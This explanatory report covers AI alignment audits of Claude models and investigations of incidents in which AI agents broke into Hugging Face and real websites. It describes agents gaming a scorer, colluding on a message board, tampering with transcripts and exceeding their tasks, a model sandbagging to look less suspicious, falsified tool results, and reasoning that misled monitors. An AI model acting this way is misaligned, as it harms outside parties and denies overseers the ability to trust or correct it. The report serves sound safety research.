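Its main worry was evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is in a test and may behave differently. Recognising a test takes much less coherence than a month-long project, so a model that loses track of its work after a day may still notice that a scenario looks artificial. METR also judged that there was limited evidence about how well the model could obscure its reasoning, because Anthropic hadn't tested this with strong methods such as fine-tuning.

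METR also knew of minor misaligned behaviours that the audit had missed, and suspected that there were others. These misses are a reason to put the chance that a dangerous goal would be exposed lower than Anthropic did, although an audit that missed minor misbehaviour could still catch a dangerous goal, especially one that affected most of what the model did.

It's also unclear what would have counted as a failed audit. Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission and falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributed most of the model's misbehaviour to overeagerness to complete assigned tasks. METR objected that Anthropic never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to suggest a dangerous coherent goal.

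METR also noticed that the model often wrote reasoning that excused incomplete work, for instance by calling a poor solution "directionally correct", and thought this might indicate a tendency to obscure what it was doing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a similar account, based mostly on work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Its author hadn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way. But on very hard tasks the models' output was often extremely misleading, and they sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The author found it hard to tell whether the models believed these excuses.

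Unreliability can also make an audit worse. An error-prone model reveals its goals more often, but auditors also have more innocent explanations for what they see. Suppose auditors in the worked example get used to sloppy behaviour and dismiss half of all alarms, both real and false. The audit now exposes a bad goal only 45% of the time, and a clean result leaves the probability of a bad goal at about 3%, five times what it was before they began dismissing alarms.

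The auditors can make mistakes too. Anthropic privately told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. METR therefore became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide things, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is evidence from real use, so evaluation awareness is less of a problem. But its strength still depends on whether a bad goal would have become apparent within a few weeks.

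### Confidence carried over from earlier models

If nobody knows how likely the audit was to expose a bad goal, the conclusion depends more on how likely such a goal was before the audit. Anthropic started with a low probability for Opus 4.6, partly because of its experience with earlier models, particularly Opus 4.5. People had used those models widely, including for fairly high-stakes work. Anthropic expected that a coherent misaligned goal would have produced warning signs by then, but it had seen none. Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and abilities, so Anthropic thought the new model was very unlikely to have such a goal.

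Anthropic limited this argument to cases where the earlier model was trained similarly and is not dramatically less capable, and where people watched it closely enough to notice early signs of trouble. It said the argument could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe. It also acknowledged that a misaligned model might decide never to risk getting caught, in which case months of good behaviour would prove little. It thought current models were very unlikely to reach that point without some intermediate failure exposing them.

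This argument depends on the *older* model, Opus 4.5, being bad at hiding things. If it was, its clean record is good evidence about that model, and some of this evidence also applies to Opus 4.6 because the two were trained similarly.

Suppose a clean audit has lowered the estimated chance that an old model has a bad goal to 0.6%, and that the estimate for a new model would return to 5% if its goals were different. If there is a 90% chance that the new model has the same goals as the old one, its estimate starts at about 1.0%. If the chance is only 50%, it starts at about 2.8%. The developer then audits the new model, which conceals its goals so well that the audit would expose a bad one only 15% of the time. A clean result leaves the first estimate at about 1.0% and lowers the second only to 2.6%. When a new model can hide its goals this well, nearly all the reassurance has to come from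 evidence about its predecessor.

METR thought scale and training had changed too much between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for strong assurance of this kind. It based this partly on information Anthropic had shared privately and partly on its own, very uncertain, measurements of the models' abilities. It wanted Anthropic to support the inference with experiments, for example by showing that changes of a similar size hadn't strongly affected earlier models' behavior. METR rated this a minor issue. In its 2025 review of the Opus 4 report, METR had itself drawn some reassurance from experience with previous models.

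### Why Anthropic gave this less weight for Mythos Preview

The next jump in capability, from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, was larger. Anthropic wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) that the two models differed more than successive models usually do, so it gave less weight to the inference from earlier models. It still counted the inference as some evidence, because it thought the parts of development that matter most for alignment had stayed similar enough. It was also less sure that its difficulty in creating coherently misaligned models would carry over to Mythos Preview, since the study it cited had used models based on the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

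Similar training can also give successive models the same fault. In February, Anthropic wrote that it didn't directly reward models in training for making their reasoning look a particular way. In April, it disclosed that a technical error had given the code assigning rewards access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much difference this had made, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. If so, anyone who trusted Mythos Preview because it was trained much like Opus 4.6 was relying on a process that may have made both models better at hiding things.

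By this point Anthropic had almost stopped arguing directly that Mythos Preview lacked the abilities needed to cause the harms it was considering. It thought the model might be able to do every task that the routes to sabotage required, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. So it generally relied only on limits to the model's covert action and reliability, arguing that the model couldn't do these tasks secretly and without practice.

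Anthropic was less confident of that claim too. It had called Opus 4.6 "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding bad goals from the audit, but Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview couldn't. When the new model reasoned at length on SHADE-Arena, it completed the hidden task undetected in about 3.8% of attempts, compared with roughly none for earlier models. (The 18% for Opus 4.6 wasn't limited to attempts with long reasoning.)

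Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on two other measures of covert ability, which surprised Anthropic. Anthropic thought it conceivable but unlikely that the model had done badly on purpose, since it would have had to plan a convincing pattern of failures without showing this in its reasoning. But in one transcript from another test, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. Though only a single case, this shows that the model would sometimes lower its score to affect what people thought of it.

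An unreliable model can also keep one kind of bad goal hidden without any skill. Auditors have many chances to find a coherent bad goal, but a model with context-dependent misalignment may be genuinely harmless outside one unusual setting. It then has nothing to hide during most of the audit, so its clumsiness doesn't help the auditors. Anthropic therefore relied less on the audit for this kind of misalignment and more on monitoring the model in real use.

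Early experience with Mythos Preview supports that choice. Anthropic reported that the most concerning behaviour in early internal use appeared during complex real work rather than in its evaluations. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to cover up what they had done. Anthropic hadn't known how much risk the model posed when it first began using it internally. It then added training against these behaviours and saw no further severe incidents of this kind in later versions.

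Anthropic said the resulting model was its best-aligned so far but probably also posed its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Critics doubted that the audit justified much confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought the process would find a dangerous model only "up to a point". He expected a model like Mythos Preview to look aligned whatever its goals were, because it has every incentive to do so and is capable enough. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* raises a similar concern, that it's hard to distinguish a model misbehaving for harmless, explainable reasons from a misaligned one.

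A critique from Redwood Research focuses on Anthropic's argument that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. It doesn't treat current assessments as crucial, because models at Mythos's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. If that's right, the risk may well be low, but mainly because a catastrophe was already unlikely before the audit, and the clean result adds little evidence of safety.

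### Weak covert capabilities in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of high-stakes sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The next company-wide report came out on 14 August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", one step higher. The August report covered models including Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and used only within Anthropic.

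*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act or reason against Anthropic's wishes without leaving evidence Anthropic would notice. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and listed that possibility among its concerns. The models' limited reliability had been one of several reasons to trust the audit of Opus 4.6, but by August most of the argument depended on the models being bad at hiding things.

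Anthropic divided the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that depends on context. It broke each part down in the same way:

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

Weak covert capabilities lower the first factor because they make a clean audit more convincing. They also lower the last factor because monitoring is more likely to catch a harmful act in time. A mistake about covert capabilities would therefore distort both factors.

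Suppose the audit and the monitoring would each catch a model with a bad goal 90% of the time. After a clean audit, the chance of a bad goal is 0.6%, and monitoring fails to prevent 10% of the harm. If each would really catch such a model only 15% of the time, the chance of a bad goal is 4.7%, and monitoring fails to prevent 85% of the harm. The expected harm is then about 70 times higher, even though the audit found nothing in either case.

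Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists without Anthropic's knowledge, the detection methods have already failed, so it would be unwise to expect much from the safeguards.

Anthropic's argument supported calling the risk "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Such an incident can raise the estimated risk even if it reveals no hidden goal, because it can show that people are worse at noticing misbehaviour than they thought. In the worked example, lowering the chance of exposure from 90% to 50% raises the probability of a bad goal from 0.6% to 2.8%, with no new evidence about the model's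 goals.

Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating and thought the claim about covert capabilities was probably true for now, but objected to the evidence for it, which came largely from evaluations. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. Anthropic held that evaluation awareness only partly undermined its audits. Mowshowitz replied that it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. This is the right case to consider, because the value of a clean audit depends on how often a model with a bad goal would pass.

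Context-dependent misalignment raises the same difficulty. Anthropic was less confident about this kind than about pervasive misalignment, but Mowshowitz thought it might be more dangerous, since a model could be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. AISI found no sabotage of research by Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview version of Opus 4.5, but also warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

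Even a model that hides nothing can pass if nobody looks. The chance of exposure is really a product:

chance of exposure = P(the model leaves evidence) × P(somebody notices it)

Unreliability raises the chance that a model with a bad goal leaves evidence, but not the chance that auditors notice it. If such a model leaves evidence 95% of the time and auditors notice it only half the time, the chance of exposure is 47.5%, and after a clean audit there is still a 3% chance that the model has a bad goal.

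Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had recently been poor at noticing problems. During its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet and in three incidents attacked real websites. Anthropic found this out only through a retrospective review of 141,006 runs, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that these were the only three incidents. Better concealment would have made little difference here, since the evidence was already in the logs.

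Auditors can also look for goals in ways that don't depend on a model's mistakes. Interpretability researchers spent several weeks of working time studying Opus 4.6's internals. Anthropic thought this work would probably have caught a coherent misaligned goal that was active in many kinds of situations. It didn't expect the work to catch a goal active only in situations the researchers hadn't studied.

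## What investigators could learn about agents' motives after incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they continued for days. They were coherent enough to do harm, so it mattered what they wanted, and they left long records of their actions and reasoning.

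The test, ExploitGym, consists of capture-the-flag exercises in which each agent must get the flag by exploiting one specific flaw in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

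The individual agents were often careless. Some crashed their own runs with risky experiments, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes proposal before going ahead. But the board helped them sustain work as a group, though nobody had designed it for that. An early organiser passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A developer who had measured only how long one agent could stay on track would have underestimated how long agents could keep a project going by handing it on to one another.

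### What the agents seemed to want

Two METR employees and Greenblatt, a METR contractor, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading.

These AI readers examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and listed every reason each one gave.

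| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI readers also judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and that roughly 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, likewise reports that the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it.

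The agents' actions fit this reading. Within hours of the first messages, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. An agent that wanted only the answer could have submitted it and finished. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and submitting the flag straight away would have worked.

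One organiser also hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. An agent that wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to stop then. But this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

OpenAI provides further evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If the agents had simply liked breaking into companies, we wouldn't expect such a strong link to unsolved tasks. But part of the link may exist because an agent that solves its task quickly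 has less time to find a message board.

### Two accounts of the motive

In July, OpenAI said its agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's later technical report gives much the same explanation. METR thinks learning about the scorer was a stronger motive, partly because many agents were already very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

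In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test. But a developer who thought the agents only wanted answers might try to keep solutions off the internet. That would do little to stop an agent that already had the answer and wanted to fool the scorer.

Wanting to pass doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some ran experiments that risked their own chances so that others could learn about the scorer. In their reasoning, they often mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective". They may have been giving up less than it seems, since many thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. One with a very large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agents' willingness to help also had limits. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting,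 because the risk to its own result seemed too high.

OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training in which agents work together through an official tool. METR didn't investigate this because the behaviour's origins in training were outside the agreed scope.

The agents also wanted credentials and infrastructure, which are useful for many purposes. This supports Thorstad's second claim, that agents with ordinary goals may pursue such resources, but not his third, that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people, although at least 20% were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts to fool the scorer. The agents knew they were going beyond their task. A few held back from particular actions on ethical grounds, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

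METR called its answers preliminary and was less confident about them than about simpler incidents. It hadn't had time to inspect the motive classifications carefully, and thought the line between seeking solutions and seeking clues about the scorer was often unclear. The 100 agents weren't a random sample of the 700. They were mostly copies of one model reading the same messages in the same hour, so the fact that 97 gave the same reason is much weaker evidence than 97 independent decisions would be.

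### Signs of the motive before the attack

A capability test could have shown that these agents could break into a company, but not that they would do it to pass an exam. The models' earlier behaviour offered better clues. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the main model in the attack, and that in one of those runs the model increasingly probed systems it wasn't supposed to use. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing. OpenAI had also trained the model to be highly persistent. By May, agents were leaving each other unauthorised notes, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop.

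Before the attack, METR had also documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, including agents overreaching on hard tasks. Someone who had studied these cases might have guessed the motive, but the scale was harder to foresee. One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and described what had surprised them.

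The behaviour also depends heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. That makes a fixed desire to break into things less likely, but we would expect this result from context-dependent misalignment.

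### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic first explained its own incidents using what its models had written. It had told the models they were in hacking exercises without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models kept calling what they found there a simulation, so in July Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real systems by mistake and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

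In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, in addition to the three it had announced. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Anthropic tested the models' explanations by restarting the models partway through the transcripts with changes to what they had seen, and checking whether they acted differently.

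| Model | How it described its targets | What Anthropic learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Strong hints that they were real barely changed its actions |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It readily gave up the task when it had an approved way to quit |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Signs that it lacked permission deterred it |
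| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | It had tried to quit eight times (Anthropic didn't run the restart experiments on this one) |

Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public code library, where 15 outside systems installed it. Separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. The original had clearly said it was dealing with real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

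If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic added hints that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

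Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. This account is better supported than the one from July because it rests partly on evidence of what changed the model's behaviour. What the model believed is less clear. Its answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other, and it admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic said the answer would be private (27% of the time, against 13%). Tools for reading its internal state found only weak signs of unspoken doubt. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and Dennett might say that in a case like this there is no exact fact to find.

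Opus 4.7 took some kind of action against the real company in about 69% of restarts. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, but a banner saying that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A transcript of Opus 4.7 attacking a real company might look as alarming as one of Mythos 5 doing so, but a developer would need to teach Opus 4.7 to check for permission and Mythos 5 to take evidence seriously.

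### Similar abilities, different conduct

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Mythos 5.1, a newer and more capable model, did so 33% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the improvement in ability.

Another comparison comes closer to holding ability constant. Anthropic made a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario with easy steps, so that it would measure willingness more than skill. The normal version of Claude Opus 4.8 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This result is direct evidence that training can change what a model will do to pass a test, and it supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarded cheating contributed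 to the real attack.

But we can't treat these percentages as rates for ordinary use. An AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the exercises that had no permitted solution, it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake.

Anthropic's audits before release hadn't predicted the incidents either. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had also dropped some training that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. At the time, its tests showed only a small decline in alignment, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks dropping this training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

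### What the records leave open

A transcript shows what a model did once, which may not be what it usually does. Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name, which looks like concern for outsiders. But when Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would still have a 57% chance of continuing after 100 actions and a 6% chance after 500. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

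The agents' written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. METR noticed a similar weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used to read transcripts, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but wasn't confident of catching it if it had.

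Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR studied. All the cases METR found were obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the official starting date, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The transcripts therefore included almost nothing from the training runs in which the behaviour had developed, or from the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

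All these incidents happened during hacking tests without the usual safeguards, mostly after an agent had got stuck. They provide little evidence of what the same models would do in an ordinary job, or if they could gain something more valuable than a passing score. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR also couldn't run experiments like Anthropic's on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR therefore based its conclusion about that model's motive on records of what the agents wrote and did, and couldn't test what would have stopped them. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
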